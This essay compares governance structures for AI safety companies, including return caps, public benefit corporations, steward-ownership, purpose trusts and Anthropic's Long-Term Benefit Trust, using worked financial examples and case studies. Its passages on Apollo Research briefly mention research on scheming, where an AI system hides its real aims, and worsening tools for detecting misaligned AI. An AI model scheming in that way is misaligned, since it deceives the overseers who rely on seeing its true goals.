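The kind of safety measure the managers propose also matters. Weiss's feature is a gamble, but many precautions work more like insurance. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves it worthless and a 90% chance of being worth $110 million, and a precaution would make it worth $96 million for certain. An uncapped half-owner would lose $1.5 million on average by agreeing to the precaution. A half-owner with a $50 million cap would gain $3 million on average, because the cap already limits the payout in the good outcome. A cap near the value of the stake makes an investor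 dislike risk of every kind, which helps when the risky choice is also the dangerous one.

### Investors who profit in other ways

Weiss also objects that many investors in AI companies don't depend on their shares for a return. A large technology firm may invest to get early access to a startup's models, to hire its staff, or to sell it computing power. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. Deals that included corporate investors supplied about 90% of the money generative AI startups raised in 2023.

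A cap on Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would not have limited its profit from selling cloud services to OpenAI or its rights to OpenAI's research. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the October restructuring. If Microsoft kept a tenth of that as profit, it would earn $25 billion, more than the $20 billion it could have received on its 2019 investment if the rumoured cap of 20 times was right. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030, or until AGI arrives if that is sooner.

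A shareholder can also get around a cap on returns by owning part of a supplier. Weiss mentions reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had an interest, including the fusion startup Helion. Even if the terms are fair, the shareholder has a reason to want OpenAI to grow faster and buy more from the supplier.

### Caps in a small safety company

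No AI safety company is publicly known to have capped the returns on its shares. Weiss accepts that caps may work better when investors have no other business with the company and the cap is low enough for them to notice. The example company would be a fairly good candidate for a cap, because its investor put in $1 million purely for a financial return.

Under the cap of five times the investment, which made the investor prefer the steady plan to the gamble, the investor would still gain on average from a safety feature with the same odds as Weiss's. The feature has an equal chance of raising the $25 million sale price by 20% or lowering it by 10%. The investor's 10% would then be worth $3 million or $2.25 million, both below the cap, for an average gain of $125,000. With a cap of 2.5 times, the investor would gain nothing from the higher price, so they would lose $125,000 on average and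 might object.

Founders can't predict a sale price eight years ahead, so they should set the cap well above what they expect the stake to be worth. If the company does better than planned, the stake may still approach the cap. At 30% growth, the stake would pass through the awkward range near the cap in about nine months, but if growth stopped there, it could stay in that range for years. The simplest protection is to give the investor no veto over safety decisions. A 10% shareholder has no such veto unless the founders agree to it, whereas each of Weiss's half-owners has one from the start.

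The objection about strategic investors applies unless the company turns them away. The most likely strategic investor is an AI developer whose models the company tests. If a developer invested $1 million under the same cap, it could never make more than $5 million from the shares, but a lenient report that let it release a model a month early could be worth far more. The cap doesn't limit that gain, so the founders would do better to refuse the money.

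They would have less choice of investors than OpenAI had. Weiss expects a cap to drive away venture funds and make it harder to recruit staff, except at a few startups famous enough to set their own terms. Losing venture funds would matter little to the example company, since most would turn it down anyway. An investor happy with the company's planned return of 2.5 times would also give up little by accepting a cap of five times. Even with a cap, the company would still need a sale, dividends or an agreement to buy back the shares to pay that investor.

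The founders also have to decide who gets the returns above the cap. At a $100 million sale, the investor's 10% would be worth $10 million, but the cap limits the investor to $5 million. If the other $5 million went to the founders, they would have slightly more reason to gamble than before, so it should go to a nonprofit or to safety research. Even then, the founders' own 90% is uncapped, and the gamble is worth $27 million to them on average, compared with $22.5 million from the steady plan. Founders who accept the argument for caps would therefore need to cap their own shares too. OpenAI capped its employees' returns as well as its investors'.

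## Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what directors must consider when they run the company but, unlike a return cap, does not limit what shareholders can earn. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs, and several AI safety organisations have adopted the same form, often when they first accepted money from investors.

The form itself brings in no money, so the example company would still have to raise its $1 million, perhaps from a venture fund.

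### What Delaware's law requires

Nearly 40 US states had a benefit corporation law by 2024, starting with Maryland in 2010 (Chen and Mezzanotti 2026, *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*). Delaware's 2013 law matters most to startups because about three quarters of venture-backed startups incorporate there. Its rules are in a short subchapter of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*.

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders, so "making AI safer" would qualify, but so would "advancing technology". Founders who want the wording to restrain later directors should choose something narrower, such as testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. Their lawyers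 may advise broader wording. The law firm WSGR, for example, recommends drafting the purpose with "appropriate flexibility".

The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The law assigns no weights to these. Directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest meet the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of their decision. A board would probably pass this test whether it spent half the company's profit on safety research or very little. Owning shares doesn't in itself count as a conflict, so a founder with a large stake can vote on how much profit to give up.

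At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, though its charter can require both.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the example company's founders abandoned safety work, only the investor with 10% of the shares could sue them, and that investor cares only about the financial return. Customers and the public can't sue, even though the charter promises the benefit to them. Directors without a conflict of interest are unlikely to pay damages for getting the balance wrong,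 unless the charter makes them liable.

A company adopts the form by amending its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Dropping the form takes the same vote. In 2013, an existing company needed approval from 90% of each class of shares to adopt the form, and shareholders who had not voted for the change could ask a court to award them the fair value of their shares. Delaware lowered the threshold to two thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020.

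The law firm WSGR expected the 2020 change to Delaware law to lead more companies to become public benefit corporations. But the change also made it easier to give up that status (Micheletti 2020, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*). The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the form still provides if shareholders can abandon it so easily.

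### B Corps and nonprofits

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. A B Corp is a company certified by the nonprofit B Lab as meeting its standards for social and environmental performance. B Lab also campaigned for the benefit corporation laws, which partly explains the confusion. A company can become a PBC without meeting the standards of B Lab or any other organization.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that this removes the pressure to make profits for investors but also rules out selling shares. They add that nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors, so nobody may be able to correct a board that strays from its mission.

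| | B Corp certificate | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A private label for companies | A legal form for a company | An organisation without owners |
| Can investors buy shares? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where does the surplus go? | To shareholders | To shareholders | Back into the mission |
| Who can enforce the mission? | B Lab, by withdrawing the label | Shareholders with at least 2% | State officials who oversee charities |

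The last row matters most to an organisation that converts. Attorneys general were able to bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it, but state officials have no such role in a PBC that no charity owns.

### Whether venture funds avoid PBCs

Some ordinary profit-seeking venture firms invest in public benefit corporations (PBCs), even though the directors may put other aims ahead of profit. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) examined every Delaware PBC that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. The 295 companies it found had raised more than $2.5 billion, partly from such firms. Their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of other startups. Many of the companies sold to consumers, who may like the label, so some may have adopted the form for marketing. The paper concluded that PBC status was a secondary factor in investors'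 decisions. PBCs were also rare. According to Weiss, the study counted 707 investments in them, during a period when venture funds made about 50,000 investments in all.

Chen and Mezzanotti had more data and a better comparison group. They identified more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024 and matched them to records of venture deals. Of the PBCs founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other Delaware startups.

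This doubling probably overstates the form's appeal, because some of the companies became PBCs only after attracting investors. When the researchers left out companies that converted and compared startups founded in the same year, the gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points. That is still large for an event that happens to about one startup in eighteen. Leaving out deals with specialist "impact" investors, who seek social benefits as well as profit, made little difference.

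The timing of conversions also suggests that venture funds don't mind the form. Of 943 companies that converted to PBCs, 372 raised venture capital at some point. Nearly 80% of these converted in or after the quarter of their first venture investment, when their investors could usually have blocked the change.

The most likely explanation is that the form helps founders and investors with similar aims find each other. A venture firm became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in PBCs in a given year after it raised a fund with social aims. When states restricted public pension funds from considering such aims, the share of local venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 1.2%. For an AI safety company, the PBC label might therefore help attract investors such as Juniper Ventures, but it is unlikely to persuade a fund that cares only about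 returns.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status does not help founders who want to escape the venture model. The average PBC deal was slightly larger than the average for other companies ($20.3 million against $18.8 million), and PBCs were at least as likely to list on the stock market. Venture funds evidently expect an exit from a PBC too. In *The hidden cost of venture capital*, Aguirre (2025) finds that venture funding shifts a company's attention to rapid growth and exit at the expense of its social performance, even when the investors call themselves impact investors.

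### Elicit

Elicit, which uses language models to automate parts of scientific research, began inside a nonprofit research organisation called Ought. In 2023 it became an independent PBC and raised $9 million in a seed round, which is a young company's first substantial sale of shares. Fifty Years, a venture fund for technology based on scientific research, led the round. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Arash Ferdowsi, a co-founder of Dropbox.

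Elicit is a borderline AI safety company. Its mission is to scale up good reasoning, which may help people deal with advanced AI, but customers buy its software to find and summarise papers. More than 200,000 researchers were using it every month when Elicit separated from Ought. Software with that many users suits venture investors far better than the example company's testing does.

The announcement describes no protection for Elicit's mission beyond its status as a public benefit corporation. That status makes it hard for investors to object if Elicit spends money on good reasoning that brings in no revenue, but it doesn't require Elicit to do so.

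### Apollo Research

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation mainly because it wanted to grow. In its announcement of 20 January 2026, it wrote that demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. A separate team now builds its monitoring software, while philanthropy still funds part of its research and AI governance work.

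Before Apollo could sell shares, it had to deal with the intellectual property it had developed as part of a charity. A charity can't simply give valuable assets to a business, because that would enrich the owners instead of serving the charity's mission. Delaware also bars its nonprofit corporations from merging with a PBC. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and then paid that amount for it.

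An outside valuation is a good safeguard, but it covers only part of what donors paid for. Apollo's staff also gained expertise and a reputation with AI developers while grants paid their salaries, and these are probably worth more to an investor than the code. Apollo replies that it had told its funders since 2023 that it might become a PBC. When it announced the change, it hadn't decided the nonprofit's future, but it promised that the remaining money would serve the same mission, perhaps by supporting research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims.

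A nonprofit in this position could ask to be paid partly in shares of the new company. If it held 2%, it could sue to enforce the balancing duty, which outsiders who care about the mission otherwise cannot do.

Fifty Years (50Y), which led Elicit's round, also led Apollo's. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Ralston's Safe AI Fund also invested. Apollo didn't announce how much it raised. It had more offers than it could accept, which probably made it easier to insist on unusual terms, most importantly two board seats for mission directors.

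### What a mission director can do

A mission director is a board member, independent of the company's management and funders, whose job is to protect its mission. Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors and allows them to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

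Mission directors are a minority on boards of every size, so their power depends on how many other directors agree with them. The table assumes that every director votes and that a proposal needs a simple majority.

| Board seats | Mission directors | Allies needed to pass a proposal | Allies needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

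On the present board, the mission director decides any question on which the other two disagree. The mission director would have the least influence on a board of five, so an investor who wanted to reduce that influence might be happy for the board to stop growing at five seats.

Besides voting, mission directors can see the company's plans and accounts and ask awkward questions before a decision is made. They can also resign, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust. But Apollo's announcement does not specify who appoints them or who can dismiss them. If ordinary shareholders can do both, the seats protect the mission only as long as those shareholders want them to. Apollo described its work on governance as unfinished.

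Since then, Apollo Research has opened an office in San Francisco and begun hiring for its monitoring software and its research on scheming. In September 2026 its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Apollo also called for "embedded" evaluators, outside testers who have the same access as a developer's employees and who publish their findings.

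A company that had become lenient with its customers would be unlikely to demand this. But the proposal would also create a lot of work for companies like Apollo, so it fits a commercial motive as well as the mission. A better test will come when the two conflict, for example if a large customer objects to a report.

### Luthien

Luthien, a young organisation that builds products for AI coding agents, had more practical reasons to convert. It had joined Seldon Lab, an accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies, for a programme that ran from January to April 2026. In a notice that may be a draft, Luthien also complains that its market is changing faster than grants arrive. It was still waiting for the US tax authorities to approve its charitable status.

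Luthien did not have to buy intellectual property from a charity, because its founders had assigned their work directly to the PBC. It discussed its existing grants with each funder separately.

Luthien's planned protections are weaker than Apollo's. Its charter lets an outside "Mission Guardian" elect a director, an arrangement Luthien compares to Anthropic's trust, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. Its two founders have signed pledges to serve the mission, and their shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders will keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company.

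That makes it very hard for investors to force Luthien away from safety, but it gives nobody a way to stop the founders if they change their minds. Postponing the appointment is understandable because a company this small may not yet know what kind of guardian it needs. Adding one later will be harder if new investors have to agree.

### What the form adds to an ordinary company

Elicit, Apollo and Luthien all gained access to investors by becoming companies, but ordinary corporations would have had the same access. The public benefit form was therefore worth choosing only if it protected something that an ordinary corporation would not. Weiss argues that it protects very little, because directors of ordinary companies can already favour safety.

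Weiss argues that directors can defend spending on safety as good for shareholders in the long run, because unsafe products lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation. If a shareholder sues, Delaware's courts rarely overrule directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. The shareholder would have to prove bad faith or a decision so wasteful that it was irrational. A startup can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, although courts examine these promises closely and won't enforce them for deliberate breaches of duty. Weiss also says that venture investors hardly ever sue founders, because other founders would then avoid them.

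This argument is convincing for everyday decisions, such as delaying a product for more tests, but less so when directors openly sacrifice profit for people outside the company. The example company could justify free safety tests for a charity as advertising, but not if its directors had written in an email that the tests would never pay for themselves. If it were a PBC, it wouldn't need to justify the tests as advertising.

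The law differs most when a company is up for sale. Directors who decide to sell an ordinary company for cash generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. Suppose two buyers want the example company at the end of year 8. A bank offers $25 million and plans to move the testers to fraud detection, while a larger testing firm offers $22 million and would continue the safety work. The board of a PBC could recommend the lower offer. The 10% investor would receive $2.2 million instead of $2.5 million and could sue, but would probably lose.

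In this case the founders own 90% of the shares, so they could block the bank's bid in either kind of company, and most of the money they gave up would be their own. The extra freedom matters more after several funding rounds, when the founders hold a minority of the shares. But by then the investors may have enough votes to reject the lower offer or replace the directors.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that the law gives ordinary directors room to consider safety, but they think other norms and practices still push managers towards profit. An investor who controls the next round of funding can influence a board without going to court. This is a good reply to Weiss, but it also counts against relying on PBCs, because the form leaves this pressure in place. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves believe a company can treat its public purpose as a pretext, and they warned in 2024 that PBC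 status would be a "fig leaf" for OpenAI if it replaced nonprofit control.

Supporters of public benefit corporations trust boards more. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take their balancing duties seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, including those that don't affect profit. Chen and Mezzanotti argue more modestly that a weak legal commitment is still better than none. Both points are fair, but they apply mainly to directors who already care about the mission.

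Some of OpenAI's critics worry instead that directors will ignore the public benefit and nobody will be able to stop them. They call the directors' duty "toothless" and note that there is no reported case of a Delaware shareholder suing to enforce it. Weiss largely agrees but says founders can solve the problem by contract in any kind of company. A charter can give a chosen shareholder a veto over specified decisions, and a recent change to Delaware law allows similar agreements outside the charter.

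Weiss also identifies a legal risk in such contracts that the PBC form should reduce, which makes the form more useful than it would otherwise seem. If an ordinary company's directors gave a safety-minded shareholder a veto, other shareholders might claim that the directors had breached their duty. Weiss thinks such a claim would probably fail. It should be weaker still in a PBC, since the charter names safety as one of the company's purposes. Apollo's mission directors have the same advantage when they vote to put safety ahead of profit.

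Becoming a PBC also has few drawbacks. Weiss worries that an unfamiliar structure may put off investors who have dozens of other startups to consider, but there is no sign of this in the data on venture deals with PBCs. A safety company that plans to sell shares therefore has little reason not to become a PBC, provided its founders don't expect the legal form to do much on its own.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

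xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how easily a company can leave. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. In April it became a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024, after 13 months, it changed its charter again and gave up the status.

Few people noticed when xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. In May 2025, xAI still described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and the change became public only that August. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems not to have known. Chen and Mezzanotti quote him explaining why OpenAI planned to become a PBC and naming xAI as another AI company with that form, about a year after xAI had given it up.

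xAI develops AI models and doesn't sell safety, and Nevada's law differs from Delaware's, so the case is only a rough guide. But a Delaware company could do much the same. It would have to hold a shareholder vote and file the new charter with the state, but its customers might never hear about it. A safety company could promise them in its contracts that it will give notice of any such change.

Founders can also make public benefit status harder to drop. Under the Delaware Code, a charter may require a larger vote than the law does, and shareholders can remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. If a change needs a simple majority, holders of half the votes can block it. If the charter requires two thirds, holders of more than a third can block it, and if it requires 90%, holders of more than a tenth can.

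A high threshold would let the example company's founders keep the form after selling most of their shares. It wouldn't bind the founders at the start, because their 90% would be enough to pass the change under any of these rules. To bind themselves, they could set the threshold at 90% and give slightly more than 10% of the shares to a nonprofit that shares their mission. At the year 8 sale price, that gift would be worth about $2.5 million.

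## Steward-ownership, golden shares and purpose trusts

Shareholders can vote to remove the mission from a public benefit corporation's charter. Steward-ownership is meant to prevent this by changing who holds the votes. The people who control the company are tied to its mission and can't sell their control for profit, and the company's profits serve the mission.

The term dates from 2015, according to Purpose Foundation's *Steward-Ownership*, a book by the German nonprofit that coined it. Some of the companies it describes, such as Bosch and Zeiss, are far older. Purpose Foundation's *Steward-Ownership Aligned Financing*, a set of slides for investors, sets out two principles:

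- **Self-determination.** People directly connected to the company's work and mission hold the power over it, and nobody can trade that power. A steward who leaves passes the votes to a successor.
- **Purpose-orientation.** The company reinvests its profits, uses them to pay for its capital, or donates them.

These principles require founders to give up a large potential payout. In the year 8 sale, the example company's founders would receive $22.5 million for their 90%. As stewards, they would instead draw salaries and perhaps receive an agreed sum for their early risk.

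### What happened at Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a common example of what steward-ownership is meant to prevent. It became a certified B Corp in 2012 and listed on the stock market in 2015. The share price soon fell well below its first-day level, and in 2017 an activist investor pressed the company to cut costs. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff that year. Etsy also gave up its B Corp certification, because B Lab's rules would have required it to become a public benefit corporation.

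A golden share, which carries a veto over a few decisions, would have stopped only part of this. Its holder could have blocked a sale of Etsy or a change to a purpose written into its charter, but a typical golden share gives no say over job cuts or the choice of chief executive. Etsy would have needed to sell the public shares without votes to keep the activist out. Investors can reasonably answer that Etsy grew faster under its new management and its share price rose many times over. Stewards who can't be removed might have protected a badly run company.

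### The golden share

To create a golden share, a company usually rewrites its charter so that only the stewards may hold voting shares, and those shares carry no right to profits. The charter can also create non-voting shares that do carry a right to profits. The golden share goes to an outside organisation, which can veto a sale of the company or a change to these rules but has no say in prices, products or hiring.

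Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate work, adopted this form in 2018. Its two owners gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it, and the Purpose Foundation received a share that lets it block any attempt to undo the arrangement.

The veto must cover sales of assets as well as shares. Otherwise a buyer could take the example company's software and hire its testers, leaving the stewards in charge of an empty company. The holder of the golden share doesn't need to know much about AI testing, because it only has to recognise a sale or a change of purpose. That makes the form cheap to run, but it also means nobody outside the company can object if the stewards keep the company and neglect its mission.

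### The purpose trust

A purpose trust can hold a company's voting shares to serve a purpose rather than named people. The founders write down the purpose and transfer the shares to a trustee. A committee usually tells the trustee how to vote the shares, above all when electing directors. Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a neglectful trustee, as most trusts do, the founders must also appoint an enforcer, who can go to court if the committee ignores the purpose. Delaware and some other US states let such a trust last forever.

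In 2022, the founding family of Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, put all the voting shares, 2% of the total, in a purpose trust. The family gave the other 98%, which carry no votes, to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting the environment.

The example company's founders could use the same division to give up control while keeping some of their financial stake. They could put the votes in a trust and keep non-voting shares that the company would gradually buy back. But if they appoint themselves and their friends to the trust's committee, as they are usually free to do, the trust may prevent a sale without adding much independent oversight.

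### The foundation owner

A foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it. Founders give or sell it enough voting shares to control their company. The foundation's board then elects the company's directors and spends the dividends on research, grants or whatever else the foundation's charter specifies.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk in this way. Through a holding company, it has about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, and the remaining shares are publicly traded. In late 2025, after a dispute over how much the board should change, the foundation replaced the chair and the other independent directors. Novo Nordisk had been falling behind an American rival, and the episode suggests that a foundation can be as impatient for commercial results as any other owner.

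US tax law makes this form hard to copy. A private foundation generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A 2018 exception lets it own all of them, but only if it didn't buy them and the company's profits go to charity. Loans would probably be such a company's main source of outside money, which may be one reason American founders have turned to purpose trusts.

### How outside investors are repaid

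A steward-owned company can't offer investors control or a sale of control. Purpose Foundation suggests offering non-voting redeemable shares instead, which the company buys back with spare cash or money from a later funding round. The cap on investors' returns can be a fixed multiple of their investment, or it can vary with time or milestones. The company can also use loans or mezzanine finance, which is repaid after loans but before shares if the company fails.

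Organically Grown Company, an Oregon food distributor that began moving its ownership into a purpose trust in 2018, has raised outside money through loans and non-voting preferred shares.

Suppose the example company puts its votes in a trust and sells non-voting shares for $1 million. It agrees to use 30% of its operating profit to buy them back until the investor has received three times the investment. The company pays $90,000 in year 1 and about $565,000 in year 8, and makes the last payment early in year 10. The investor receives $3 million, a return of about 19% a year, without the company being sold.

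| Revenue growth per year | Last payment | Investor's annual return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 of year 34 | About 8% |
| 30% | Month 2 of year 10 | About 19% |
| 58% | Month 7 of year 7 | About 25% |

The table assumes that the operating margin stays at 15% and the company makes payments throughout the year. For simplicity, the return calculations use the end of the year as the date for all of that year's payments. Using monthly dates instead would raise the 19% return to about 21%.

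At 30% growth, these terms are generous to the investor, who would have earned only 12% a year from ordinary shares and the year 8 sale. The founders could reasonably ask for a cap of twice the investment, which would end the payments in year 8 and still earn the investor about 14% a year. But an investor who doubts the growth forecast has good reason to refuse, since a company that never grows would take more than 20 years to pay even $2 million.

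At a 15% margin, 30% of operating profit equals 4.5% of revenue, but the two differ in a bad year. If the example company lost the customer that provides half its revenue, it would have no profit and owe nothing that year under the profit share, whereas a financier with a 6% share of revenue would still collect $60,000.

However, the company usually can't deduct share buybacks from its taxable profit. At a 25% tax rate, it would pay $75,000 in tax and $90,000 to the investor in year 1, leaving $135,000 of its $300,000 profit to build anything new.

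The investor has no votes and no prospect of a buyer, so the contract must provide nearly all the investor's protection. It should limit the stewards' salaries, since higher pay means lower profit, and give the investor access to the accounts. An investor might also reasonably ask for temporary votes if payments fall too far behind, but founders who agree could lose control in the kind of crisis for which they created the trust.

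A conventional fund would struggle even if every contract worked as intended. If half the companies in the earlier $100 million fund returned nothing and the other half repaid three times the investment, the fund would collect $120 million, and its investors would get back about 1.16 times their money after ten years. Such investments therefore suit people who will accept a low return, or who can find companies that rarely fail.

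### Whether foundation-owned companies last longer

Purpose Foundation promises a "positive impact on companies and stakeholders" in its slides and cites research from Denmark, where the data are unusually good because foundations own many of the largest companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others, a finding supporters often quote. It also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and replace their managers less often.

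Selection could explain much of this difference, because founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail. Most wait until the business is established and has survived its riskiest years. Suppose that ownership has no effect on survival, and that every company has an 8% chance of disappearing in each of its first 15 years and a 2% chance in each later year. A new company would then have a 17% chance of lasting 40 years, while one that was already 15 years old would have a 45% chance of lasting another 40.

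Comparing survival rates also favors companies that can't be sold. When a larger firm buys a healthy startup and absorbs it, the startup no longer counts as a survivor, even though its owners may be happy with the sale. A company owned by a foundation that never sells can't disappear this way. This is an advantage for a founder who wants the company to stay independent, but it doesn't mean the company is better run.

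Foundation ownership seems to do little harm to profits. Thomsen and Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies, and perhaps slightly better. This is surprising because a foundation has no owner who gets richer when the company does well. But listed companies are among the most successful of their kind, so selection affects this comparison too.

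*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compares foundation-owned companies with one another, which avoids part of the problem of comparing them with companies under other kinds of ownership. Companies tended to perform better when the foundation's board kept some distance from them, for example by having few members who also sat on the company's board. This doesn't prove that distance improves performance, but it supports critics who want the OpenAI Foundation and its company to share fewer directors.

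None of this research covers young AI companies. Most of the Danish firms were already profitable when a foundation took control, whereas the example company would be looking for its first $1 million.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has adopted part of the steward-ownership model, although it develops AI models and is therefore not an AI safety company. Its outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it first became a Delaware public benefit corporation and then added a purpose trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a class of shares, Class T, at the end of its third major funding round. Only the trust may hold these shares, which let it elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The trustees are supposed to have no financial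 interest in the company.

Anthropic kept the trust when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed in October, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes, without a cap |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, without a cap |
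| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, so the founders' single Class F share decides those seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to choose four directors since February 2026.

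Anthropic's founders can keep their voting power even if their wealth shrinks, but they lose it if too many of them leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new share issues can't dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date.

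Anthropic partly follows the first principle of steward-ownership. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share carries a right to profits, so the people who hold most of the formal power don't receive dividends for holding it. But the founders own large numbers of ordinary shares, so they gain a great deal if the company rises in value.

Anthropic doesn't follow the second principle of steward-ownership. Zinner estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale, and none of the investors accepted a cap on returns. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares in a fund for public benefit, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. These gifts are very large, but they don't limit the other shareholders' claim on the profits.

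### The seat that decides the majority

The trust does not fully control its majority on Anthropic's board. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

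The trust can therefore fill three seats without the committee's approval, and the founders' share can fill three. The designated director casts the deciding vote if the two groups split. This may be why Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge one of the trust's choices. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that stock-exchange rules would normally require the committee's members to be independent directors. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from that rule and allows Amodei to serve.

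One of the trust's four seats has also been vacant since a director resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company's charter before the listing. The board was split evenly between the trust's directors and the others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The seat was still vacant in late October. The trust could have filled it sooner, so it was partly responsible for its own weakness.

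The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It can choose and advise directors, but it can't order the company to delay a model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, saw nothing in the prospectus that clearly required managers to leave such a decision to the board (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

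Much then depends on the trustees. They choose new trustees and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They have no obvious reason to please investors, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body and not a safety body.

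### Whether investors can remove the trust

The oldest criticism of the trust is that shareholders could get rid of it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026, before the listing documents became public, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors.

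The charter that loops examined in October contained no such power. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. The post suggested that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic has since published it with its listing documents, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement from several parties. If ending the trust required a large majority of the general vote, outside investors couldn't do it alone, because the founders hold 50.1%.

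Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, think investors *should* have a way to remove the trust. They point to Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever shares. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

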